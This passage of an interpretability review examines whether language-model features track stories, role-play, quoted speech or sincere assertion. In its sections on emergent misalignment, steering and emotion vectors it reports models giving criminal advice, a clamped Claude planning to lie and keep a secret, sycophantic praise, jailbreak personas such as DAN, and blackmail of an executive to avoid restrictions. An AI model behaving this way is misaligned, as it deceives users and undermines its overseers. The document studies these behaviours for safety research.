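The way Liu and colleagues average activations could produce this result by itself, because every NarraDetect passage has five sentences and the selection step doesn't correct for sentence length. A feature with an activation of 10 on each full stop and 0 everywhere else would average 50/75, or about 0.67, in a fairy-tale passage of 75 tokens and 50/250, or 0.2, in a contract passage of 250 tokens. If stories tend to have shorter sentences, this feature will seem to follow narrativity although it responds only to full stops.

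The labels may also be incomplete. A model might collect information about a sentence at its final token, so a feature could fire on full stops in stories but not in contracts. Comparing the feature's activation on full stops across genres would show which explanation is right.

A feature's label is only a modest guide to what the feature tracks. Liu and colleagues trained a classifier to predict a feature's dimension from its label. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy for which 1 is perfect, was 0.53 to 0.58, compared with 0.33 for guessing. A language model given only the labels did slightly worse, scoring 0.47 to 0.50. In Gemma, three almost identical labels about punctuation belong to features in three different dimensions.

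Single features show the same problem. Neuronpedia labels one in the last layer of Gemma-2-2B "narrative elements related to character roles and relationships within a story". The words this feature makes more likely include "mage", "fey" and "arcane", so it may have more to do with fantasy vocabulary than with relationships. Another, in the older Gemma-2B, has a label about names of individuals "in a narrative context" and a listed density of 0.198%. It could easily be a detector for names in any context. Token-injection tests, which insert the words that most strongly activate a feature into unrelated text, can check for this kind of mistake.

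Single neurons seem to have the same weakness. *Atomic Literary Styling* (Enkhbayar, 2025) reports that the GPT-2 neurons that best separated Melville's prose from an imitation responded to things like short words and clause boundaries, though the paper's effect sizes are inconsistent.

### Effects on reading and truthfulness

Herman's theory holds that people use stories to make sense of events, so Liu and colleagues checked whether the features contribute to anything besides storytelling. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy changed when they ablated the features, after subtracting the change from random ablation. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

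| Test | Task | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| XStoryCloze (English) | choose the right ending for a four-sentence story | −9.1 ± 2.3 | −6.4 ± 1.9 |
| CosmosQA | answer questions about unstated causes and effects in personal blogs | −2.8 ± 2.2 | −1.6 ± 0.9 |
| OpenBookQA | answer a science question with the help of a given fact | +2.6 ± 2.5 | −0.3 ± 0.4 |
| TruthfulQA | prefer a true answer to common misconceptions | +2.8 ± 2.2 | +2.5 ± 2.2 |
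| FaithDial | prefer a reply that sticks to the supplied facts | −2.0 ± 1.2 | −0.7 ± 1.1 |
| BEGIN | prefer replies that the source supports | +0.5 ± 1.6 | +0.5 ± 1.4 |

Ablating the features lowered performance on the two tests that use stories but not on the science questions, as one would expect of story features. The features came from English passages, but in Gemma the ablation also reduced XStoryCloze accuracy by 5.0 to 7.6 points in Russian, Chinese and Hindi, which suggests that they don't respond only to English wording. In Llama the changes in these languages were too small to distinguish from zero.

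It is less clear that the models use these features to *reason* about events. XStoryCloze consists of stories, and ablating the features changes the activations more on stories, so some extra damage on this benchmark is likely whatever the features do. Liu and colleagues also admit a circularity in using story tasks to show that narrative features help models make sense of the world.

The last three rows test an idea closer to commitment, that models produce falsehoods by filling gaps with plausible stories. If they do, removing story features should make true answers relatively more likely. The TruthfulQA results support this slightly in both models, but Gemma's accuracy before ablation was 25.0%, barely above the 22.6% expected from guessing. FaithDial shows the opposite effect in Gemma, and BEGIN shows no effect. Liu and colleagues did not correct their significance tests for the number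 of comparisons, so the smaller effects may be chance. All three tests also compare the probabilities a model assigns to fixed answers. A change in these relative probabilities doesn't show that the model would make fewer false claims in its own text, or that any feature marks the claims it puts forward as true.

### Features in generated books

Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability*, derived their categories from a model's writing, whereas Liu and colleagues decided in advance what makes a text a story. They fine-tuned a base model, Ministral 3 14B, on about 6,000 public-domain books, each preceded by a prompt and a plan. They avoided a chat model because training for honesty and directness can interfere with writing unreliable narrators and characters who lie.

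Their SAE has 82,944 features, 64 of which are active on each token. A language model read 3,600 samples of generated text and proposed labels for recurring patterns. The researchers merged these labels into a list of 1,632, and the language model then marked the words where each pattern appeared. Features that were active around the marked words became candidates and got new names based on the passages where they were active.

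To test a candidate, Zierstek and colleagues compared two possible next words at one point in a text, such as "conflict" and "peace". A model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, before it converts the scores into probabilities. The test uses the difference between two logits:

$$J = \ell(t^+) - \ell(t^-)$$

Here t⁺ is the word that fits the feature's name and t⁻ is the alternative. The conversion treats both words alike, so $e^J$ is simply the ratio of their probabilities. The support score is the amount by which J falls when the researchers ablate the feature. They kept five features and one family of related features:

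| What the feature seems to support | Cases tested | Mean support | Cases in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| conflict with high stakes | 24 | +0.847 | 79% |
| immediate threat | 24 | +0.527 | 83% |
| investigation of a hidden truth | 32 | +0.142 | 62% |
| survival at a cost | 64 | +0.138 | 61% |
| secret or uncanny discoveries | 32 | +0.018 | 44% |
| explanatory paragraphs about a plot (a family) | 216 | +0.016 | 53% |

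A support of 0.847 means that removing the feature typically divides the ratio by $e^{0.847}$, or about 2.3. For the features in the last two rows, removal typically divides the ratio by about 1.02, and in roughly half the cases it raises the ratio, so there's little evidence that these features do what their names suggest.

The first two features have clear effects, but the test can't show that they are about storytelling. The largest effect came from removing the first feature, which divided the ratio of "conflict" to "peace" by about 4. Any feature that makes words about danger more likely would do this, including one equally active on news reports about a war. Running the same test on nonfiction would help separate a story feature from a topic feature.

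The features in the last row fire on prose *about* a story, which sets out its premise, its alliances and their consequences. Such prose concerns invented events but would probably get a low narrativity score, because it explains the plot without narrating it. None of the six results concerns who is speaking or whether a narrator is reliable, although lying characters were among the researchers' reasons for starting from a base model.

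### Genre and literary style

Simple classifiers can detect genre without a dictionary. In *Beyond Tokens in Language Models*, Benito-Rodriguez, Nasufi and colleagues (2025) trained such classifiers on the averaged activations of Mistral-7B to sort passages into narrative, speech, explanation, instruction and code, with an F1 score of up to 0.98. But a chat version of the same model had written these passages, and GPT-4 had labelled them. On real web pages, in overlapping categories such as opinion and personal blogs, the best score was 0.71. Dictionary features are instead useful because researchers can turn them up or remove them one at a time.

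Presa and de Oliveira (2026), in *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, looked in the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B for features that correspond to techniques from writing classes. For "show, don't tell", they wrote 60 scenes and gave each model three versions of the instructions: write freely, avoid clichés, or convey emotion through the body and the senses without naming it. They chose the feature that rose most between the first version and the third, as long as it wasn't prominent in the second. The cliché version is a sensible control because it helps exclude features that respond to any request for better prose.

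When steered with the chosen feature, Gemma opened a scene about a couple breaking up over dinner by describing clinking silverware, a hissing steamer and murmuring voices. The result in Llama is less convincing. Its steered scene mentions a "melancholy veil", which names an emotion, and stronger steering turned the story into academic prose. The evidence for both features is mainly sample passages like these, so it is hard to say how reliably the features work.

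Presa and de Oliveira also found a Llama feature for defamiliarization, the technique of describing familiar things as if they were strange. They found none for free indirect discourse, in which the narration takes on a character's thoughts without a phrase like "she thought". They suggest that this technique may depend on structure, including the absence of such phrases, and so may not correspond to any single feature. Of the three techniques, it has the most to do with who is speaking, because it blends the narrator's voice with the character's.

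*Qwen-Scope* gives a simpler example of a style feature. When a feature for classical Chinese was turned up, a Qwen3 model continued a modern Chinese story in a classical literary style without changing the story's direction.

Presa and de Oliveira used chat models, so they could also ask the models about themselves. When they asked Llama about its internal experience, steering with the "show, don't tell" feature produced lines such as "my body is a story being read". In the grid of six settings, this resembles the move from cell (a), a plain answer about oneself, to cell (f), a literary one. But the answer now also referred to a body, so steering toward a literary style seems to add some of the content that usually comes with that style.

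A second Llama feature, which they call "reverent-grateful", changed the style of the answers without removing the denial. The answers still included "I am not alive. I am a machine", but continued lyrically. They then also suppressed a feature linked to stock phrases such as "As a language model". A panel of language models judged 25 answers to questions about Llama itself. Nine had substantial lyrical or autobiographical content, but in eight of those a disclaimer came first. In this small sample, it was much easier to change Llama's style than to remove its disclaimers. The experiment doesn't show whether Llama would have kept to the lyrical claims if challenged.

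### Why a story score can't test commitment

Narrativity is a different property from fictionality. NarraDetect's narrative genres include memoirs, biographies and histories, which their authors normally present as true. A feature chosen because it follows narrativity should therefore be active on a memoir as well as on a novel, and a person's true account of nearly drowning would get a high narrativity score. Such a feature may also miss role-play. In cell (b), the ship's computer's plain answer, "I am afraid of being switched off", has a central figure but no sequence of events and hardly any world, so it would probably get a low score.

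The features that Liu and colleagues found are closest to register detectors, which respond to wording. Some also follow the structure of a story. The bicycle example is good evidence of this, because removing different groups of features took away the central figure or the sequence of events. It is not evidence for a frame marker, which would have to respond to a plainly written role, or for a commitment marker, which would have to distinguish the memoir from the novel.

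Averaging over a passage also discards who says what. A feature that fires only inside quotation marks and one that fires only on the narration around them could have the same average and the same correlation with narrativity. Using a base model is another limit because it has no default speaker, so cells (a) and (f) don't exist for it. To study story features in a chat model, researchers need to compare stories, role-play and ordinary answers.

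Base models could still be used for a closer test than any of these studies ran. A researcher could put the same first-person passage under two title pages, one calling it a memoir and the other a novel. The sentences, central figure and events would be identical, so any difference in a feature's activity on the passage would have to come from the title page. On Searle's account, the memoirist asserts the sentences, while the novelist only pretends to.

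## Quoted speech and character voice

Several studies look for the features behind a trait that the Assistant shows, such as malice or secrecy, and then check what other text activates them. Much of that text is speech, either spoken by characters or quoted from real people.

### Finding what changes in a malicious model

Training a chat model on a narrow set of bad answers, as in the insecure-code result, can make it generally malicious, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o by training it on wrong advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. After training on wrong advice about cars, GPT-4o told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank, start a Ponzi scheme or counterfeit cash.

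The researchers wanted to know which features this training had changed. They used an SAE with 2.1 million features, which they had trained on the middle layer of the base version of GPT-4o as it read pre-training text. The search had four steps:

1. They ran the original and retrained models on 44 prompts that might bring out malice, such as a question about what the model would do as ruler of the world. For each feature, they averaged the activation over all tokens outside the system message.
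2. They ranked the features by how much this average had risen across nine retrained models, and kept the top 1,000.
3. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of these features and kept the 40 that made it most malicious. For each of the 40, they then found the highest strength that left no more than 10% of the answers incoherent.
4. They kept the ten features with the largest effects and read the passages on which each one fires.

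Step 3 selects features for making GPT-4o malicious, so the final ten are expected to do that. Subtracting them also made the retrained models less malicious, which is more informative because the researchers hadn't selected for it.

The feature with the strongest effect, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, ranked only tenth by increase in activation. When they increased its activation in the original GPT-4o and prompted the model for one wish, the output was a wish for unlimited control over everyone's lives. They describe the style as that of a comically evil character. The increase in this feature's activation also separated every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one. The increase was clear when 5% of the training examples were bad, but malicious answers appeared only at 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

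The descriptions of five of the ten features mention fiction or narrative. One, for first-person reflective prose and dialogue, sounds close to framed first-person speech. But when the researchers repeated the ranking on the training examples instead of the 44 prompts, this feature fell out of the top 1,000, while the toxic persona feature ranked 58th. Many of the 44 prompts ask for opinions, preferences or plans, so the first-person feature may have risen on them just because the retrained models gave more personal answers.

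### Villains, sarcasm and the people who quote them

Wang and colleagues looked up the four strongest features in two public collections, one of web pages and one of chatbot conversations.

| Feature | Fires most on web pages | Fires most in chats |
|---|---|---|
| toxic persona | quotations from morally questionable characters | jailbreaks, and passages that a user has flagged as offensive |
| sarcastic advice | long passages of deliberately bad advice | requests for sarcasm, and the answers to them |
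| sarcasm and satire | sarcasm in reported speech | requests for sarcasm, and the answers to them |
| sarcasm in fiction | sarcastic remarks by fictional characters | sarcastic prompts and sarcastic role-play |

Each row shows a feature that fires both on someone else's words in a web page and in conversations where the Assistant may be producing such words itself. In the third and fourth rows, the web pages mostly quote or report a speaker, and the chats include answers in the Assistant's own turn. The features therefore don't seem to depend on quotation marks.

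These features don't seem to depend on fiction either. Some of the passages that Wang and colleagues display for the toxic persona feature quote real people, including two wartime airmen joking about firing on houses and the speakers in a news report on awards for sexist remarks. None of the passages displayed for "sarcasm in fiction" is obviously fiction. They are an anecdote about a disability, a writer's account of a conversation over vodka, and an exchange of emails about a logo. A better description of that feature might be "a sarcastic reply in a dialogue".

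The toxic persona feature responds to instructions to take on a role. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get a model past its safety training. Some jailbreaks describe a character for the model to play, while others give a pretext for a harmful request, such as historical research or a novel. Wang and colleagues collected 15,000 jailbreak prompts and 15,000 ordinary instructions, and had a language model pick out the prompts that describe a persona. The feature's peak activation is higher on a randomly chosen persona jailbreak than on a randomly chosen ordinary instruction 96% of the time, and higher than on a randomly chosen jailbreak of another kind 93% of the time.

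The second comparison suggests that the feature responds to more than a harmful request, since both kinds of prompt are attempts to get round the rules. But the grading model looked specifically for personas that were "atypical and transgressive", so the comparison doesn't show that the feature is a frame marker. A frame marker should fire just as readily on an instruction to play a kindly librarian, and testing ordinary instructions is a poor substitute for testing that. So far, the results fit a feature for nasty speakers at least as well as a feature for roles.

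The sarcasm features may instead act as a reversed commitment marker, which fires when a speaker doesn't stand behind a sentence. Steering with the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend illegal acts more often but didn't make it get more facts wrong, while steering with the "sarcasm and satire" feature did produce factual errors. Some of those errors may not be assertions, since someone who sarcastically calls a terrible plan brilliant isn't asserting that the plan is good. A reversed commitment marker should fire on sarcasm even outside any role, story or quotation. It would also have to fire on a role played without sarcasm, and Wang and colleagues don't report whether the sarcasm features do.

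The type of bad advice also mattered. Models trained on cartoonishly wrong advice, such as never to see a doctor, gave more satirical or absurd answers and had higher activity on the "sarcasm in fiction" feature. Subtly wrong advice tended to activate a feature for understatement. Both kinds of model can count as misaligned, although the first sounds as if it is joking.

OpenAI's o3-mini writes out its reasoning before it answers, and the original model often mentioned there that it was ChatGPT. After reinforcement learning that rewarded bad answers, the reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" or DAN ("Do Anything Now"), a rule-breaking character from well-known jailbreaks, though no user had asked for either. The retrained models are therefore hard to place in the grid of six settings. Their malicious answers look like cell (a), where the Assistant speaks for itself, but some of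 their reasoning reads like cell (b), where the model plays someone else.

### Repeating the experiment on open models

The GPT-4o features are not public, but other researchers have repeated the work on models that anyone can download. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) used chat versions of Llama, Qwen and two generations of Gemma. They trained one copy of each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice and another on good advice in the same subject. Comparing these copies is better than comparing a model before and after training, because any change caused by the subject alone should appear in both. The copies trained on bad advice gave malicious answers 17 to 35% of the time, compared with at most 0.4% for those trained on good advice.

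The general pattern replicated in all four models. Training on bad advice strengthened features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play, and weakened features for refusal, empathy and the Assistant's identity. Most of the features that changed were unrelated to these themes and responded to particular tokens or the layout of a conversation. The researchers chose about 30 promising features per model by reading their labels, then used them to steer the copies trained on good advice. About one in five of these features produced malicious answers. For some of them, the table gives the highest rate of malicious answers reached with no more than 10% of answers incoherent, along with the highest rate that training on bad advice alone produced in the same model.

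| Model | Feature | Fires on | Malicious answers with steering | With bad training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Harmful Jailbreak Persona | requests to become uncensored or evil | 62% | 35% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Megalomaniacal Declarations | villainous statements of intent, often in quoted speech | 36% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Propagandistic Praise | grandiose titles and claims | 25% | 27% |
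| Qwen2.5 7B | Roleplay Persona Detector | role instructions, name tags, stage directions | 16% | 27% |

Features drawn at random from the 200 with the largest increases almost never had this effect. In Llama, for example, their best rates averaged 0.06%, compared with 2.2% for the features the researchers chose. Three of the four Llama features that worked had also turned up in an earlier replication that used a different selection method.

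The results also differed from those for GPT-4o in that no single kind of feature dominated all four models. In Gemma 2, the three strongest features produced three kinds of malice on the same prompt: a wish for worship, rigid rules about gender, and calls to mass action. How much a feature had risen did not predict how well it worked for steering, which is consistent with the toxic persona feature ranking only tenth in GPT-4o.

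The evil character that Gemma 3 adopted under steering sometimes added that its cruel plans were hypothetical. A villain in a novel would not need this disclaimer, so steering may have changed how the model spoke without fully removing the Assistant's habits.

Role-play features rose and Assistant-identity features fell, as one would expect if the model had stopped speaking as the Assistant. Steering results partly support this explanation. Adding Llama's "Assistant role-claims" feature cut malicious answers from 23% to 1.7% in the model with bad medical training. Subtracting Qwen's role-play feature brought the rate below 5% in the medical case, but lowered it only from 21% to 14% in the legal case and from 27% to 18% in the security case.

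The labels make it hard to tell whether these features respond to role-play or to the tone that comes with it. The description of Qwen's role-play feature mentions an "unhinged" and unethical tone along with stage directions, so the feature could be responding to the tone. A Gemma 3 feature is titled "Informal Expressive Register", but its description covers instructions to adopt a persona, a role or a style. The words it makes more likely include "sarcastic", "scathing" and "emoji". It could respond to the informal register, the role-play frame or both. Testing the features on a polite character written in plain prose would help to separate these possibilities.

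Vetter and colleagues also took the features that had worked and ran them over a million web documents. The documents that activated them most were largely blogs, opinion pieces and descriptions of characters on fan sites. Some features also activated on first-person accounts of abuse and reports about vigilantes. As with GPT-4o, real and invented people activate the same features.

Training a model on the 1,000 documents that most activated a feature made that feature more active in 21 of 23 cases. It didn't reliably make the model malicious, even when Vetter and colleagues cleaned up the documents and presented them as answers to suitable questions. The highest rate of malicious answers was 4.6%, in a Gemma 3 model that gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. Training Gemma 3 on new questions and answers that another language model generated from the documents produced a rate of 10.4%,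 compared with 4.0% when the seed documents were picked at random. One interpretation they offer is that bad training attaches an existing persona to the Assistant instead of creating a new one. If so, a feature for villainy could be separate from whatever attaches the villainy to a speaker.

Chen and colleagues (2025) worked with persona vectors, directions that each represent a whole trait, such as evil or sycophancy. These are not dictionary features, but Marks and colleagues report that the evil vector splits into finer SAE features for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories, each of which fires on ordinary text about its subject. Training data, system prompts and examples in the conversation can all move a model along the same vector, so a high reading can't show whether someone asked the model to play an evil character or training changed its default behavior.

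### Secrets, chatbots and game characters

Templeton and colleagues had already found features of this kind in Claude 3 Sonnet. One, for secrecy, fires on discussion of black operations and anonymous donations. When they clamped it to five times its maximum, Claude planned in its written reasoning to lie to the user and keep a secret. Another, for sycophantic praise, fires on lines of dialogue that flatter emperors and evil masters. When they clamped this one to the same multiple, Claude heaped praise on a user who claimed to have invented the phrase "Stop and smell the roses". A separate feature for *sarcastic* praise fires on mocking comments in online forums. Marks and colleagues list sarcasm among the traits that steering brings out in the Assistant, although the worked example in Templeton and colleagues' paper is flattery.

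Templeton and colleagues used features to change a claim that the Assistant makes about itself. They asked Claude to forget a word, which it can't do while the word is still in the conversation. By default, Claude claimed to have forgotten it. Just before the answer, a feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active. This feature also fires on characters facing a hard choice and on forum users who feel torn. Clamping it to twice its maximum activation made Claude reveal the word and explain that it can't forget. Clamping a feature for openness and honesty also worked.

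This test is useful because we know whether the claim is true. It shows that features from other people's speech can change what the Assistant says about itself, but not that either feature normally tracks whether the Assistant endorses a claim. Making the Assistant franker, or more inclined to discuss a difficulty, would be enough to produce the better answer.

Some features are active on a wide range of prompts in the "Human:" and "Assistant:" format. One of them responds to chatbots in other text, such as people asking Amazon's Alexa whether it is happy. Another responds to dialogue and to the idea of an assistant, and its strongest examples include a game character's line labeled "NPC". When Templeton and colleagues clamped this second feature to minus two times its maximum, Claude dropped the Assistant persona and answered more like a human. The feature evidently contributes to that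 persona, but it can't be what separates the Assistant from a role, because text about game characters and secretaries also activates it.

Templeton and colleagues also asked Claude questions about itself and removed the features that were active on a similar question about the weather. The remaining features included ones for robots, destructive AI, consciousness, emotions, entrapment and ghosts. The researchers warn against reading these as signs of an inner life, since a model might use an emotion feature while explaining that it has no emotions. A feature that responds to the *topic* of fear would fire on both "I am afraid" and "I am not afraid", so it wouldn't be a commitment marker. The researchers' wider list of features relevant to self-representation includes one for inanimate objects that display desires or sentience and another for inanimate objects that lack it.

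The training text for this dictionary contained no conversations in the "Human:" and "Assistant:" format, so the SAE must have learned these features from examples of chatbots in films and on forums. Strikingly, the features also work for Claude. But the dictionary may lack features for anything that occurs only when the Assistant speaks, and so may the GPT-4o dictionary, which came from a base model and pre-training text. Marks and colleagues similarly warn that features left over from pre-training may be easier to interpret than new ones, so researchers may overestimate how often models reuse features.

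### Emotion directions taken from stories

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al., April 2026), Anthropic's study of Claude Sonnet 4.5, is a useful comparison because it finds directions for emotions without a dictionary. For each of 171 emotions, the model wrote 1,200 short stories about a character who feels it. To get the "emotion vectors", the researchers averaged the activations over each emotion's stories, subtracted the average across all the emotions, and removed patterns that are also common in neutral text. Unlike an SAE, this method finds only the concepts that the researchers name in advance.

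Vectors from third-person stories clearly affected the Assistant. The researchers had Claude choose between pairs of activities from a set of 64, and used its choices to give each activity an Elo score. Steering with the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised its score by 212 points on average, and steering with the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. In a test where an AI assistant could blackmail an executive to avoid restrictions, steering with the "desperate" vector made blackmail more frequent, and steering with the "calm" vector made it less frequent.

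The researchers then tested whose emotion the model represents. They had a model write dialogues between a human and an AI assistant, with an emotion chosen at random for each speaker, so the two could differ. They computed separate vectors for each speaker's emotion during each speaker's turns, which gave four vectors per emotion. The vector for the Assistant's fear during the Assistant's turns had nearly the same direction as the vector for the human's fear during the human's turns. The vectors for the fear of whoever was not speaking were almost perpendicular to these. So the model distinguishes the two participants by who is speaking rather than by who is the Assistant.

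The vectors hardly changed when the researchers replaced the labels "Human" and "Assistant" with generic names, or when they presented the same dialogues as a story the Assistant was telling at a user's request. The vectors from the original stories were closer to the present speaker's emotions than to the other speaker's, even though a narrator describes the character from outside in those stories. These results fit the persona selection model, in which the Assistant draws on the same resources as any other character.

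It would be easy to conclude that Claude doesn't represent the difference between a story and a conversation, but the method can't show that. Suppose that the activations in stories are the sum of a vector s, which is present in every story, and a vector for the emotion. The average for fear is then s + e(fear), and the average across all the emotions is s + ē. Subtracting one from the other gives

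$$(s + e_{\text{fear}}) - (s + \bar{e}) = e_{\text{fear}} - \bar{e}$$

The subtraction removes the story vector s, along with anything else that all the stories share. If ordinary conversations had a quite different vector in its place, the same subtraction would remove that too, and the two fear vectors would still match. The result is therefore good evidence that Claude doesn't use separate directions for fictional fear and the Assistant's fear, but it isn't evidence against a frame marker.

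The study found that the emotion vectors follow whichever emotion matters for the next few words. It did not find a signal that stays on for as long as a character has an emotion. If a text says that one friend is calm and another is anxious, the matching emotion returns in the later layers when the text mentions one of them again, so the model can look up a character's state without keeping it active throughout.

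Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a lasting signal of a speaker's emotion by training a classifier on speakers whose emotion was sometimes hidden or irrelevant to what they were saying. In one condition, a speaker with a given emotion wrote a story, and the classifier identified the speaker's emotion from 15 options with 76% accuracy, compared with about 7% for guessing. The classifier may not reliably separate an author's state from the content of the fiction, though, because on natural documents it responded weakly, and mostly to passages with little emotional content. The researchers suspect that it had learned quirks of its training examples.

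Two smaller findings relate more closely to commitment. When a user wrote about *not* feeling an emotion, the vector for that emotion was active in the early layers but dropped almost to zero in the later ones. Later layers can therefore distinguish a denial from a claim that uses the same emotion word, a difference that a dictionary from an early layer might miss. The study also describes a representation of "deflected" emotion, for characters who stay outwardly calm when one would expect anger. This mismatch between a character's situation and what the character expresses can occur in fiction as easily as in a sincere conversation.

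### A trait without a speaker

The toxic persona feature fires on quotations, on prompts that ask the model to play a villain, and on answers from a retrained Assistant that hasn't been asked to play a character. These correspond roughly to cells (d), (b) and (a) in the grid of six settings. A register detector, a frame marker and a commitment marker should each be inactive in at least one of those cells. The feature matches none of them, because it tracks the kind of person who would say such things. A developer who saw only this feature's activation couldn't tell whether the model was quoting a threat, acting one out or making one.

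This is a limit of trait features, and the model may still have the missing information. Representing a trait separately from its owner would be efficient, since one direction could represent malice in every villain, real or invented, and a second could represent the speaker's status. The emotion study shows that Claude does something similar in conversations, using one direction for an emotion in the person speaking and another for the same emotion in the person listening. The studies covered here report no comparable result for fictional and sincere speakers. Their searches mostly began with a trait, so they could easily have missed a feature that stayed the same for kind and cruel characters.

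The role-play and Assistant-identity features in the open models are better candidates, because they moved in opposite directions as the models became malicious. To find out what these features track, a researcher could compare the Assistant with an equally helpful and polite character speaking the same lines. Neither would be malicious or sarcastic, so any difference in the features would have to come from the role.

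## Comparing prompts and tracing attribution

To isolate the effect of a role, researchers can ask a model the same question with and without an instruction to play that role. Any feature whose activation differs between the two runs must be responding to something in the instruction, though that could be its wording as easily as the role. Researchers can also start from an answer and trace back to the features that produced it.

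### A mathematics teacher and a quiz contestant

Wang, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Reasoning through Interpretable Role-Playing Steering*, compared prompts in this way to make models reason better. Their method, SRPS (Sparse Autoencoder Role-Playing Steering), uses two roles. For arithmetic, the prompt tells the model that it is an excellent mathematics teacher and that the user is a student. For common-sense questions, the prompt casts the model as a contestant in the final of a general knowledge quiz and the user as the host.

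Neither role involves fiction in Searle's sense. The first is little more than an instruction to be good at mathematics. The second sets up a pretend contest, but the contestant is supposed to give correct answers to real questions, so the usual commitments of assertion still apply.

The researchers ran 1,000 questions with and without a role prompt, using five wordings of each role. They averaged each feature's activation over the tokens of each prompt, leaving out punctuation and very common words. For feature i, they then computed two differences between the versions: the rise in average activation, μ, and the rise in the share of prompts on which the feature is active above a threshold, δ. The feature's score combines strength and frequency:

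$$\text{score}_i = \mu_i + \beta\,\delta_i$$

The weight β was at least 3, which favours consistent features over strong ones. With β = 3, a feature that rises by 1.5 but becomes active on 20% more prompts scores 1.5 + 0.6 = 2.1. A feature that rises by 0.4 but becomes active on 80% more prompts scores 0.4 + 2.4 = 2.8.

The 15 features with the highest scores form the steering vector:

$$v = \sum_{i=1}^{15} \alpha_i d_i$$

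Here $d_i$ is a feature's direction and $\alpha_i$ is its average activation on the role prompts. The researchers dropped the role prompt, added a multiple of $v$ to the residual stream at the last token of the question, and rescaled the result to its original length.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the prompt contained no worked examples. GSM8K and SVAMP test arithmetic, and CSQA tests common sense. The role-prompt column shows the score for the best of the five wordings.

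| Model | Test | Plain question | Role prompt | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 40.3 | 38.1 | 44.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SVAMP | 59.8 | 54.6 | 63.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | CSQA | 31.9 | 27.3 | 39.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | GSM8K | 18.4 | 24.3 | 22.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | SVAMP | 31.6 | 55.1 | 34.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | CSQA | 17.2 | 25.9 | 20.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | GSM8K | 39.1 | 49.7 | 39.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | SVAMP | 37.5 | 75.3 | 45.1 |
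| Gemma-2-9B | CSQA | 41.7 | 46.4 | 48.1 |

Across all 27 settings, including those with one or four worked examples, steering beat the plain question in 25 and tied in two. The role prompts beat the plain question in only 12. But the gains from steering were mostly small once the prompt had examples. Llama's gain on CSQA, for instance, fell from 7.9 points to 0.4 with four examples. Gemma-2-2B's 17.2% on CSQA is below the 20% expected from guessing among five options, so many of its answers probably named no option. Some of the improvement from steering may therefore come from getting a model to give a usable answer. Steering strength also varied by setting, from 3 to 35, which made it somewhat easier for steering to succeed.

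The results don't suggest that steering reproduces the effect of the role prompt. If the vector captured what the prompt does to a model, the two should at least change scores in the same direction. In Llama, the role prompts made all three scores in the table worse, while steering made them better. In Gemma-2-9B, both raised the SVAMP score, but the role prompt raised it by 37.8 points and steering by 7.6.

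The selected features seem to represent vocabulary rather than a role. The top feature for arithmetic promotes words such as "math" and "mathematics", and the top one for common sense promotes "quiz" and "trivia". Others concern tutoring, contestants and hosts. SRPS averages activations over the whole prompt, including the role instruction, so a feature for the word "quiz" gets a high score simply because the instruction contains that word. Some steered answers open with "Math is a process." In Gemma-2-2B the researchers steered the last layer. No later layer could process "contestant" as a role, so the vector could only change the scores of possible next words. Averaging over only the question, which has the same words in both versions of the prompt, would have been a better way to look for a role.

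### Role labels and role maps

A feature in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B sounds closer to a frame marker. Its Neuronpedia label, which OpenAI's o4-mini generated automatically, describes it as flagging requests to set up or begin a "role play" scenario. The feature comes from layer 11, in a dictionary of 131,072 features, and has a density of 0.017%, or about one token in 5,900. Neuronpedia lists no known activations for it, so readers can't check the label against its top texts. The words it promotes don't help check the label either, since they are fragments of code and of several languages.

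The label gives "role", "play", "scenario" and "setting" as typical words, and the feature may detect only those words. A frame marker should activate on "From now on you are a ship's computer", which sets up a role without using any of them, but not on "The role that price setting plays in this scenario", which uses nearly all of them without setting up a role.

Demir (2026) compared whole sets of features in a five-week project for BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety. Demir gave the chat version of Gemma 3 27B a range of personas, recorded which of about 65,000 features at layer 40 each persona activated, and built an interface for browsing the results. The main direction of variation ran from assistant-like roles to roles heavy in role-play, such as the pirate. This agrees with earlier work on the "Assistant Axis", which found a similar direction without a dictionary. Conversations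 in which the model drifted from its usual manner also moved along this direction.

This direction seems to vary with how much the character resembles the Assistant. It probably isn't a frame marker, because a model told to be a consultant is playing a role just as much as one told to be a pirate, and a frame marker should respond equally to both.

### Eight personas in Gemma-2-2B

The SRPS features were active on a role prompt, but they may not have contributed to the answer. *Persona Subgraphs* (Murugan, 2025) used attribution graphs to look for features that did. It compared eight personas in Gemma-2-2B by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of features two personas share divided by the number found in either. The similarity averaged 21.3% and ranged from 15.9% to 27.1%.

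This sounds like less overlap than it is. If two personas use 1,000 features each, a similarity of 21.3% means that they share about 351, or 35% of each persona's features:

$$\frac{351}{1000 + 1000 - 351} \approx 0.213$$

Each persona also had between 620 and 1,369 "signature" features, concentrated in layers 21 to 24 of the model's 26. Amplifying them at strengths of 1.0 to 1.5 reliably changed the output. Murugan thinks this suggests that personas are high-level behavioural programs built on top of lower-level language processing.

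They could also be sets of vocabulary. An attribution graph works backwards from particular output words, so two answers with different words will involve different features whoever is speaking. Features in the last few layers often act directly on the choice of the next word, so layers 21 to 24 are a likely place to find a pirate's "arr" or a scientist's "hypothesis". Steering doesn't rule this out, because amplifying pirate vocabulary would also make a model sound like a pirate.

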